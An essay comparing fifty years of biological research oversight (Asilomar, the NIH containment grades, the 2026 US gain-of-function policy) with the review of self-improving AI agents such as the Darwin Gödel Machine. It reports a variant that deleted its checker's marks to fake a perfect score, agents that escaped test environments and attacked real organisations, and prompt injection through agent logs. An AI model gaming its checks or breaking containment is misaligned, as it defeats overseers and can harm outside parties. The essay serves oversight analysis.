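# Oversight precedents for scientific research with unforeseeable results

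## What it means to judge research before its results are known

Advance review means deciding whether and how research may proceed before its results exist. Most scrutiny of science comes afterwards, when referees read a paper or another laboratory tries to repeat an experiment. Ethics committees review studies of human subjects beforehand, but mainly to protect the participants. A different kind of advance review began in biology in the 1970s, after molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and some of them feared that the products could escape and harm people outside the laboratory. US officials later extended such review to research that someone could misuse and to research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Their latest rules date from July 2026.

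An experiment worth running has an uncertain result, so reviewers must judge research that neither they nor the applicants can fully describe. They have done this for fifty years, with tools that range from sealed rooms to lists of forbidden outcomes. Some AI researchers now face a similar problem because they build systems intended to produce things that nobody specified.

### Terms from the biological rules

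Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. The best-known product is bacteria that carry the human gene for insulin, and diabetics have injected the insulin they make since the 1980s. Gain-of-function research is a broader term for any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Taken literally, it includes the insulin bacteria and drought-tolerant maize. The dispute is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous, for example by making them more lethal or better at spreading.

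Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The result may be only a published paper. A project can be both DURC and gain-of-function research, as several of the most contested influenza experiments were.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or the July 2026 policy for short, defines biosafety as the practices, controls and containment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure or release. It defines biosecurity as the protection of organisms and information against theft, misuse and deliberate release. A torn glove is therefore a biosafety problem, while a stolen vial is a matter of biosecurity. An unexpected result can raise both problems if it leaves a laboratory with a strain more dangerous than its containment was designed for and notebooks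 that explain how to make another. The policy also identifies a category called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal money may no longer support.

### Three ways for a result to be unforeseeable

"Unforeseeable" covers at least three predicaments, and a rule that copes well with one of them can be useless against another.

Sometimes reviewers can name a possible outcome but cannot estimate its probability, a situation we can call unknown odds. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, were studying whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The feared outcome was easy to state, but nobody could have given a defensible probability for it beforehand. Both teams found that it could happen in ferrets, and the first US policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) followed in March 2012. A comparable case in AI is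 a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and run software) breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which it runs. That outcome is also easy to name, but its probability depends on the model, the sandbox and, if the agent rewrites itself, code that does not exist yet.

In other cases, the kind of harm is familiar but the particular instance is a surprise. Australian researchers looking for a way to make mice infertile, as pest control, reported in 2001 that they had created a mousepox virus that killed mice that should have been resistant, including vaccinated ones. Virologists already feared viruses that could defeat a vaccine, but the team had not been trying to make one. People disagree about whether the researchers should have expected the result, but the case helped persuade a US National Research Council committee in 2004 to recommend advance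 review for research open to misuse.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides an AI example of an unknown instance. The researchers set a self-modifying coding agent to fix a fault in its underlying language model. When given a long enough text, the model would write a record of a test run in which every test passed, though it had run nothing. The researchers scored each new variant of the agent from 0 to 2. The program marked every genuine use of a tool, and a copy of that mark in the model's own prose was treated as the sign of a fake. Over 150 iterations, one variant legitimately reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the marks, which left the detector nothing to find. It did this even though the agent had been told to leave the marks alone and the researchers had hidden the checking functions from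 it. Scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for is an old problem in machine learning, called reward hacking, but this particular trick was new.

That leaves harms of a kind nobody has described. Every example has to come from the past, because describing the harm takes it out of the category. Mirror organisms are a recent case. These would be living things built from molecules that are mirror images of the ones in all known life, and the fear is that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one. Biologists set out the danger at length only in December 2024, so a review committee ten years earlier would have had no reason to raise it. In AI, something similar happened with prompt injection. Around 2022 people noticed that a language model trained to follow instructions would also follow instructions that it met in a web page or an email it was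 supposed to be summarising. A reviewer of language models in 2018 might have worried about bias and fake news, and would hardly have had a line on the form for hostile commands in ordinary reading matter. (Security engineers can point to older relatives of the attack in database software, so even this example is not perfectly clean.)

Whether a danger is an unknown instance of a known kind or an unknown kind depends on how broadly the headings are drawn. The July 2026 policy puts mirror organisms in a footnote to an existing heading, the enhancement of an agent's harmful consequences, which would make the danger an instance of a kind that was already known. But a heading that broad would not have led anyone in 2012 to ask about the handedness of molecules. Reviewers need headings that suggest what to look for, so the practical test seems to be whether the existing list would have prompted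 a competent reviewer to ask the right question.

### The five parts of a review

A system for reviewing research in advance, in any field, needs rules on what triggers a review, what unit of research the reviewers examine, what standard they apply, who decides, and what they may order. The July 2026 policy is a current example that covers all five.

The researcher's own prediction triggers the review. Before applying for federal money, the scientist in charge of a life-science project must attest in writing whether the work meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or of "potential" DGOF research. A scientist who fails to foresee a dangerous result will attest that it meets neither, and the project will avoid review unless an audit catches the mistake. The central review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. Purely computational work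 mostly stays outside the prohibition, even when it yields designs for new organisms. Under the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, by contrast, using recombinant DNA was enough to trigger oversight, whatever result the applicant expected.

The unit of review is the research proposal, and the U.S. government requires scientists to keep re-evaluating the work after it is funded and to tell the funding agency if its aims change. The unit could instead be anything from a single experiment to a line of research across many laboratories. Small units are easier to judge, but a series of harmless steps can add up to something that no reviewer has assessed. Reviewers of a large unit see the whole, but they have to forecast several years of work that the applicants themselves have not planned in detail.

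Reviewers under the July 2026 policy judge research by whether it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and whether serious harm to society could follow. American reviewers have at various times used other standards, such as comparing the expected benefit with the risk or asking only whether the laboratory's barriers were strong enough.

The scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution prepare an assessment of risks and benefits. A single national body of officials and experts then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Besides approving or refusing a project, these bodies can require changes to the experiments, attach safeguards as a condition of the grant, and cut off money afterwards if the scientist breaks the terms. Scientists whose project turns into DGOF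 research along the way must stop it themselves and report it.

### From the 1974 moratorium to the July 2026 policy

American oversight regimes have answered these five questions quite differently. Oversight began with a public letter from the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues, and for the first two years it depended on scientists restraining themselves.

| Date | Regime | What it did |
|---|---|---|
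| July 1974 | Voluntary moratorium | Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments |
| February 1975 | Asilomar statement | Scientists meeting in California replaced the moratorium with containment graded by risk |
| June 1976 | NIH Guidelines | NIH made containment and prior review a condition of its funding for recombinant DNA work |
| March 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Funding agencies began to screen work on 15 listed agents and toxins for seven kinds of effect |
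| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Universities and other institutions took on part of the screening |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government withheld new money for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 2017 | P3CO framework | Health officials set up case-by-case review of funding for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and the pause ended |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | The government merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one |
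| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered new rules |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government barred federal money for DGOF research and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 |

NIH revised its guidelines several times after 1976. Policymakers' concern shifted from accidents towards deliberate misuse in the years after 2001. Policy has changed much faster since 2024. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices to grant-holders under the executive order, dated 7 May and 18 June 2025. The second concerned terminating or suspending work already in progress. The suspension remains in force until the funding agencies have issued their own guidance, due within 180 days of the new policy, and the new review system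 is in place.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. That is fair for this category, but outright bans on research are older. The 1976 NIH guidelines already prohibited several classes of recombinant DNA experiment.

### What makes an AI system open-ended

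An open-ended AI system is meant to produce surprising results, whereas a laboratory usually gets them while looking for something else. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness formally in terms of three things: a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (programs, designs, proofs, game strategies), an observer who watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss on artifact T of an observer who has studied the artifacts up to number t, and E[…] for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets two conditions.

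Novelty means that for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any time t, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict than all those so far.

*Learnability* means that for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

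*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) restates both conditions with the observer's learning as a separate step. The observer learns a predictive state M(t) from the history of artifacts up to time t, and the inequalities compare the losses of earlier and later states. The substance is unchanged, but the restatement makes clear that "the observer at time t" refers to what someone knows at that time.

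An invented example shows how the two conditions can hold together. An observer who has studied the first t artifacts gives artifact T, in the form it eventually takes, a probability of 1/(1 + T − t). The loss, or surprise, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives one bit and a probability of one quarter gives two. One observer stops studying artifacts after artifact 2, while another continues to study each one as it appears.

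| Artifact to predict | Observer frozen after artifact 2 | Observer who has studied all earlier artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 bit (probability 1/2) | 1 bit |
| 5 | 2 bits (1/4) | 1 bit |
| 9 | 3 bits (1/8) | 1 bit |
| 17 | 4 bits (1/16) | 1 bit |

The frozen observer's surprise rises without end, which is novelty. Learnability is the fall in surprise at a given artifact as the observer studies more of the earlier ones. Artifact 17 carries 4 bits of surprise for someone who stopped after artifact 2, 3 bits for someone who stopped after artifact 10, 2 bits after artifact 14 and 1 bit after artifact 16. In this example, the diligent observer's surprise never reaches zero, because even someone who has read every earlier artifact faces a coin toss over the next one.

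A committee that approves a project once, at the start, is like the frozen observer. If it keeps monitoring the project, it is more like the observer that keeps learning, though it still learns about each artifact only once the artifact exists. The loss measures only surprise, so it doesn't show whether surprising artifacts are also unforeseeably harmful.

Novelty and learnability are both needed, as Hughes and colleagues show with a television that displays random noise. Suppose the screen picks one of eight patterns at random each second. An observer soon learns the odds, and from then on each pattern carries 3 bits of surprise. The surprise never reaches a new high, so there is no novelty, even though nobody can predict the next pattern. Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels give no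 information about the next one, so studying them does not help and the learnability condition is not met.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends as much on the observer as on the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but cannot learn from them, an engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien understands them but may find nothing new. They give human observers priority for safety reasons. They also allow for observers with limited time. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, stopped producing novelty after about a month of training, so they class it as open-ended with a horizon of roughly one month. Some time limit is necessary because the strict conditions cover an infinite future, and no finite run could confirm them. The novelty condition is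 also slightly weaker than it looks, because the loss must keep reaching new highs but can do so in ever smaller steps and stay below a ceiling.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One of the clearest attempts at this sort of behaviour in a working system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built in 2025. "Gödel Machine" refers to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change, tests the result and keeps the change if it works.

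The process starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model wrapped in a program with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The process changes this program but not the model's weights. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

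The way parents are chosen keeps the search from favoring only the highest-scoring agents. Each agent in the archive gets a weight, which is the product of two numbers. The first, 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))), rises with the agent's test score a. The second, 1/(1 + n), falls with n, the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent that still has room to improve keeps a weight above zero.

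After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The best human-designed open-source agent at the time scored 51.0% on the same portion of SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Absolute scores from 2025 date quickly. The comparisons with cut-down versions of the system are more interesting because they show where the gains came from.

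| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50-task subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, almost all of the gain disappears. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that performed worse than their parents. A supervisor who discarded every agent that did worse than its parent would have ended that line, and nobody could have known at iteration 4 that it would lead to the best agent.

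The improvements were sensible and rather dull. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose among them. Nobody had specified any of these changes, though an experienced programmer might have guessed most of them. The improvements also carried over to other models. With a newer language model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. About half of the agents the system produced could still edit code.

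The researchers ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, kept a full record of every change, and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in the coding runs. They also acknowledge that the machine is not truly open-ended, because its tasks and its procedure for choosing parents are fixed. Their results are test scores, which don't show whether the archive meets the conditions of Hughes and colleagues. Someone would have to measure how well an observer predicts each new agent. A human reading the code changes would probably find them novel and learnable for a while, and then less so.

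Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the record of all its descendants, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another successor. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with the original system, is the most relevant to oversight. In it, the agent may also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The new version roughly matched its predecessor at programming and also improved at other kinds of tasks. When it predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, its score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71, although the zero reflects answers in the wrong format and so exaggerates the improvement.

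In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and gave them a new task, grading mathematical solutions. They then measured how much better an agent each could produce within 50 iterations. Agents with the evolved improvement procedure gained 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents with the original procedure gained nothing in the median run. The evolved procedure alone, without the rest of the evolved agent, accounted for 0.62. This procedure decides what to change next, so a review committee would most want to understand it at the outset, but it had become more effective by the time the agents began the new task. The researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, humans still fixed the tasks, the scoring and how parent agents were chosen.

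### The test project

The test project is a hypothetical case, modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, on which each oversight idea from biology can be tried. A research team proposes to start with one coding agent and let it rewrite its own code over thousands of generations, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80. The language model at the core stays fixed. Every variant that still works goes into an archive, any variant in the archive may become a parent, and the whole process runs in a sandbox with a complete log. The team will measure success by scoring variants on programming tasks, but its proposal has no target design for the final agent, because the purpose of the run is to find out what that agent will be. The team asks for permission before the first generation.

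Reviewers would have difficulty with this proposal even before considering its dangers. A biologist's application names an organism and a property to study, but this one can name only a starting point and a procedure. It is unclear whether reviewers should assess the whole run, each new agent, or each change to the code. The speed of the work makes this choice harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce its 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly one every four hours. Under the July 2026 policy, the national review body has 90 days to make a recommendation on one proposal. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, the test project would produce some 500 new agents while reviewers considered the first.

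## Containment that does not depend on predicting the result

Reviewers who cannot assess 500 agents individually could assess the sandbox instead. Molecular biologists came to a similar conclusion in February 1975, when they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end their voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody there could predict what the new organisms would do. But microbiologists had handled dangerous germs for decades, and much of what they knew about keeping germs inside a laboratory applied to any germ.

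### The Asilomar statement

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Scientists would therefore consider the possibility of escape when choosing a bacterium and a laboratory, before the work began. The statement proposed four levels of containment, each including the precautions of the level below it.

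| Level | Experiments it suits | Physical precautions | Biological barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking | None |
| Low risk | The work makes new kinds of organism, but the evidence suggests they will not be much more harmful or harder to treat | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws off fine droplets | Existing strains, with safer ones as they appear |
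| Moderate risk | The work could produce something with a significant potential for disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High risk | The disease or damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

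Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to contribute most to containment. These barriers depend on the host, which is the cell (usually a bacterium) that receives the foreign DNA, and the vector, which is the virus or small piece of DNA that carries it in. The host should need such specific conditions that it cannot survive in nature. The vector should grow only in that host, so that the foreign DNA does not spread to other organisms when the host dies. Even if a worker carried such bacteria past the air lock on a sleeve, the bacteria would die outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought such strains could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also insisted that anyone relying on a "disarmed" host test it rigorously first.

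"Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1975) recommended deferring three kinds of experiment because no available barrier seemed good enough: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any recombinant organism able to make a harmful product.

The scheme's designers acknowledged that "no set of containment procedures can anticipate all situations", and that no classification of experiments by risk could either. They called the levels provisional and left each scientist responsible for deciding whether special circumstances called for something stricter. Containment therefore still required some foresight. A sealed room holds a microbe whether or not anyone has predicted what the microbe does, but someone has to decide which experiments go in the sealed room, and that decision rests on a guess about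 the product.

### How NIH graded the barriers

The NIH Guidelines of June 1976 turned the idea into a grid of physical and biological containment levels. The biochemist Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, explained in her journal article *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that every permitted experiment needed a level of both kinds of containment, so that each could cover for a failure of the other.

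The physical containment levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 progressively added safety cabinets, restricted access and lower air pressure, and P4 was an isolated, maximum-containment facility. Time's *Doomsday* described one of the first P4 facilities as a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence on the NIH campus, with air locks, showers and sealed cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves.

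The biological levels took their names from *E. coli* K12, a strain of gut bacterium that laboratories had kept for decades. EK1 meant K12 itself, with vectors that could not promote their own transfer to other bacteria. K12 does not usually settle in a healthy human bowel, although it can pass through alive. EK2 required a strain or vector that geneticists had deliberately weakened, and laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems and no EK3 systems.

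The protection provided by a limit of one in 100 million depends on the number of bacteria involved. Singer estimated that a typical laboratory accident would involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escape and the DNA has the maximum permitted chance of surviving in each, the chance that it survives in any of them is about one in 100,000. But a dense culture can hold a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres can hold about 10 trillion, and the same rate would leave around 100,000 survivors. This may help explain why both Asilomar and NIH worried about large volumes.

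Some public commenters on the draft wanted NIH to forbid the use of *E. coli* because strains other than K12 live in every human gut. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reproduces the reply of NIH director Donald Fredrickson. He argued that biologists had studied K12 more intensely than any other organism and that an unfamiliar host would raise all the same questions again, so he preferred a barrier whose weaknesses people knew.

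Like the Asilomar scientists, NIH did not rely on containment for every experiment. Singer acknowledged that P4 combined with strong biological containment could probably hold even the most dangerous recombinants, but NIH barred experiments with them because of the harm a failure would cause. It also banned any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment, however useful the organism might be.

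### Random pieces of primate DNA

NIH's handling of one type of experiment shows how much a containment grade could depend on what researchers didn't know. Suppose that in early 1977 a biologist wants to put random fragments of a monkey's whole DNA into bacteria to find out what the fragments do, which was called a shotgun experiment. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, lists this among the chief worries of the time, because biologists had not fully mapped the DNA of either the donor or the host and could not say which genes would end up in which bacterium.

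The biologist would first check that the experiment was not on the prohibited list, which covered dangerous pathogens and cells known to carry them. Next, the biologist would check whether the DNA was a mixture or a purified piece. NIH assumed that a mixture was more hazardous because it was more likely to include a harmful gene that nobody knew about. Finally, the biologist would look up the donor.

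| Source of the random fragments | Containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |
| Primate embryos or reproductive cells | P3 + EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 |
| Plants | P2 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 + EK1 |

The monkey DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Since no EK3 system existed, the biologist would have to find one of the few P4 facilities or wait.

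NIH gave two main reasons for being stricter when the donor was more closely related to humans. The first was that if a bacterium started making a protein from the foreign DNA, the protein was more likely to affect people if it resembled one of their own. Fredrickson's example was a bacterium that could make insulin, which he thought might be a benefit if contained and a nuisance or a danger if it got out. The second reason, which he considered more concrete, was that animal tissue can carry hidden viruses, and a virus from a primate is more likely to grow in human tissue than a virus from a fish. NIH gave embryos a lower grade because their tissue is less likely to contain viruses. David Hogness, a biochemist on the NIH advisory committee, added that the more a stretch of DNA resembles human DNA, the more easily it might insert itself into a human chromosome.

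The NIH containment levels were reasonable guesses. The committee that drafted the guidelines wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", and it split 8 to 4 in a vote on whether embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates should have a lower level. Some commenters on the draft wanted to ban experiments with DNA from primates, other mammals and birds, while others thought the rules for these experiments were too strict. According to the history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, an advisory committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization regarded the NIH levels in early 1976 as the most that anyone needed.

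Peterson also reports a deeper objection from some scientists, who thought any gene could be harmful, depending on where it landed in the new DNA and what else was in the cell. If they were right, the donor's place on the evolutionary tree would be a poor guide to the product's danger. But an organism misjudged in this way would still have been behind a barrier, even if a weaker one than it needed, whereas a regime that relied on prediction alone would have had no safeguard left once the prediction failed.

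The grade could fall as the biologist learned more about the DNA, even though the monkey it came from was just as closely related to humans. If a DNA fragment was at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes, the requirement dropped by one step, such as from P4 to P3. Once the biologist had isolated a single line of bacteria, worked out what DNA it carried and shown that the DNA was harmless, P2 with EK1 was enough if the funding agency agreed.

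### The British scheme

British regulators graded experiments under a scheme named after Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist who co-wrote the Asilomar statement. Assessors rated the probability of three steps toward harm, called access, expression and damage. Access meant that the organism, or the foreign DNA in it, got into a person. Expression meant that the foreign gene produced its protein there, and damage meant that the protein hurt the person.

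If the ratings are treated as the chances of three successive steps, they can be multiplied. The ratings below are invented to show the arithmetic, and British assessors used their own scale. A rating of 1 means the step is certain or nobody can rule it out.

| Experiment | Access | Expression | Damage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin gene in an ordinary laboratory strain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
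| Insulin gene in a weakened strain | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Unknown gene in an ordinary laboratory strain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unknown gene in a weakened strain | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1 million |

The insulin gene gets a 1 for expression because the scientist wants the bacterium to make insulin. It gets a low rating for damage because a little insulin in the gut is unlikely to do harm. With an unknown gene, a cautious assessor has to put 1 in both columns, so the combined figure depends only on access. Unlike a table of donors, the method shows the scientist where to improve the experiment. Replacing an ordinary strain with a weakened one makes the combined figure a thousand times smaller for either gene.

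These assessments divided British laboratory work into four groups, each with its own level of containment. In *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, Taylor, an insider who was secretary to the government's advisory committee on the subject, says the method made assessments consistent and contributed to the field's good safety record. The scheme did not last, and the University of York tells its scientists in its safety guidance that a Brenner assessment is no longer sufficient. In many cases, according to the guidance, it did not reliably indicate the containment needed, especially as genetic modifications became more complex and novel. The method multiplies three estimates, which are hard to make well when the work is novel.

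The test project would get quite different grades under the American and British approaches. NIH required safeguards at least as strict as those for the most hazardous parent of the recombinant. The parent in the test project is a coding agent of the kind programmers run every day on ordinary computers, so under that rule alone the project would start at something like P1. This seems too low, because the purpose of the run is to produce agents that can do more than their parent. NIH's reasoning about shotgun experiments fits better. Under that reasoning, the grade would rise because nobody knows what will be in the mixture. It would rise again because the product closely resembles the things it could affect, since an agent that practises on real software is well suited to the computers outside.

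Under the British scheme, the test project resembles the unknown gene. Expression rates a 1 because the team wants agents that work. A cautious assessor would also give damage a 1, because there is no target design to assess. The combined figure then equals the chance that an agent reaches something outside the sandbox, so the case for allowing the run depends on keeping that chance very small.

### What the case for containment assumes

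These rules suggest why a committee can approve an experiment with an unknown product, although neither Asilomar nor NIH stated the argument in this form.

1. The barrier works whatever is inside it.
2. The product cannot leave as information. To do harm outside, the thing itself has to get out.
3. The product does not look for a way out.
4. People can test the barrier separately, before anything dangerous is behind it.

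If all these conditions hold, the committee needs to know only how good the barrier is and does not have to predict the result. Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s came close to meeting them. The test project has trouble meeting each one, some more than others.

### A barrier for any contents

Physical containment works almost regardless of what is being contained. An air filter, for example, traps particles of a given size whatever genes they carry. Containment that relies on weakened bacteria is harder to make independent of the experiment, because the foreign DNA becomes part of the barrier. Berg and colleagues admitted that hardly anyone knew whether added DNA would help or hinder a host's survival in nature. A gene that repaired the host's weakness would have undone the containment. NIH dealt with this partly by measuring the survival of the DNA on the vector, preferably the inserted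 piece, as well as the survival of the bacterium.

The nearest thing to P4 for software is a computer with no connection to any network, in a room that few people can enter. It would contain a more capable agent about as well as a less capable one. Most sandboxes are weaker than this. They are programs that allow some actions and block others, and they contain mistakes. An agent can get out if it happens to do something the designers overlooked. A more capable agent is more likely to do this, so how well a sandbox works depends on the agent inside it.

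The test project may also need an outside connection. If the fixed language model runs on another company's servers, each agent needs a connection to it, and somebody has to make sure that nothing else passes through. Running the model inside the sealed room would solve this problem but would require a good deal of hardware.

Biological containment has a rough counterpart here. A coding agent can do little without a language model, much like a bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory. An agent that copied itself to an outside computer would be inert if it could not reach a model. But many companies sell access to language models, others give models away, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to models other than the one it had evolved with. A team could try to build agents that work only with one model, held in one place. That would be closer to the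 spirit of EK2, but the agents rewrite their own code, and a later generation might remove the restriction because it hindered their work.

### Products made of information

In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a scientist at one of NIH's institutes, was getting requests for samples of a hybrid virus he had made. Once he had published his results, custom obliged him to send samples to anyone who asked. According to Peterson, Lewis thought the hybrid was hazardous and wanted to supply only scientists who understood the risk and had adequate laboratories, and his superiors agreed that he should limit distribution. He could do that because people needed a physical sample from him, which his paper did not provide.

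That separation between the organism and the knowledge was important to the rules of the 1970s. The NIH Guidelines confined organisms and left scientists free to publish. NIH even recommended that papers describe the containment used, so that anyone repeating the work would be forewarned. (Biologists can now build some viruses from a published sequence, so the separation has weakened in biology too.)

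In the test project, sharing an agent's code releases the agent, because an agent is a text file and a perfect copy of it is the agent. A researcher who emails the best variant to a colleague, prints it in an appendix or puts the archive online has released it. Sharing the log would also release the agents, because it records every change to the code and anyone could rebuild them from it. Researchers in the 1970s could learn nearly everything they wanted from an organism while leaving it in the cabinet. The test project's team can learn the scores and measure how the agents behave without releasing them, but they have to take the final agent out of containment to use it or let other people check it.

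A strict reading of the 1976 rules would treat handing over the agent as a deliberate release and forbid it, though the agent is probably what the team's funders want. The team could still carry out the run to study what such a process finds. A committee could therefore approve the run but withhold permission for release until someone has examined the result.

Information leaving the sandbox can also do harm before it reaches the people running the experiment. If the test project has a separate language model read the agents' logs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, a model that may run outside the sandbox will be reading text written by an agent inside it. A sentence in the logs that looks like an instruction could then act as a prompt injection, even if the agent didn't intend it to.

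### Agents that look for a way out

A bacterium may drift out through a gap, and selection will favour any mutant that survives outside. NIH therefore recommended plant-disease strains with two separate defects that could not mutate back. However, a bacterium cannot study its containment and plan an escape. The engineers of P4 laboratories therefore planned for accidents, leaks and careless people, and did not need to plan for an adversary inside the cabinet.

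Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own, and described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

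Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly.

These cases support only limited conclusions. All of them involved tests of hacking, so the models were supposed to attack something, and Anthropic's tests went wrong partly because of how people had set them up. The test project gives its agents ordinary programming tasks. Agents that fix bugs in open-source software get much less practice at breaking into systems and are not told to try.

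Still, the test project's reviewers ought to worry about METR's conclusion that the Hugging Face attack seemed to have come mainly from an effort to understand how the test's scoring worked. On that explanation, an agent could break containment because something outside the sandbox would help with its task, even if it had no desire for freedom. The test project has a scorer, as does almost any system that improves by trial and error, so the same motive could arise there. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that deleted its checker's marks had the same kind of incentive, though it stayed inside the sandbox.

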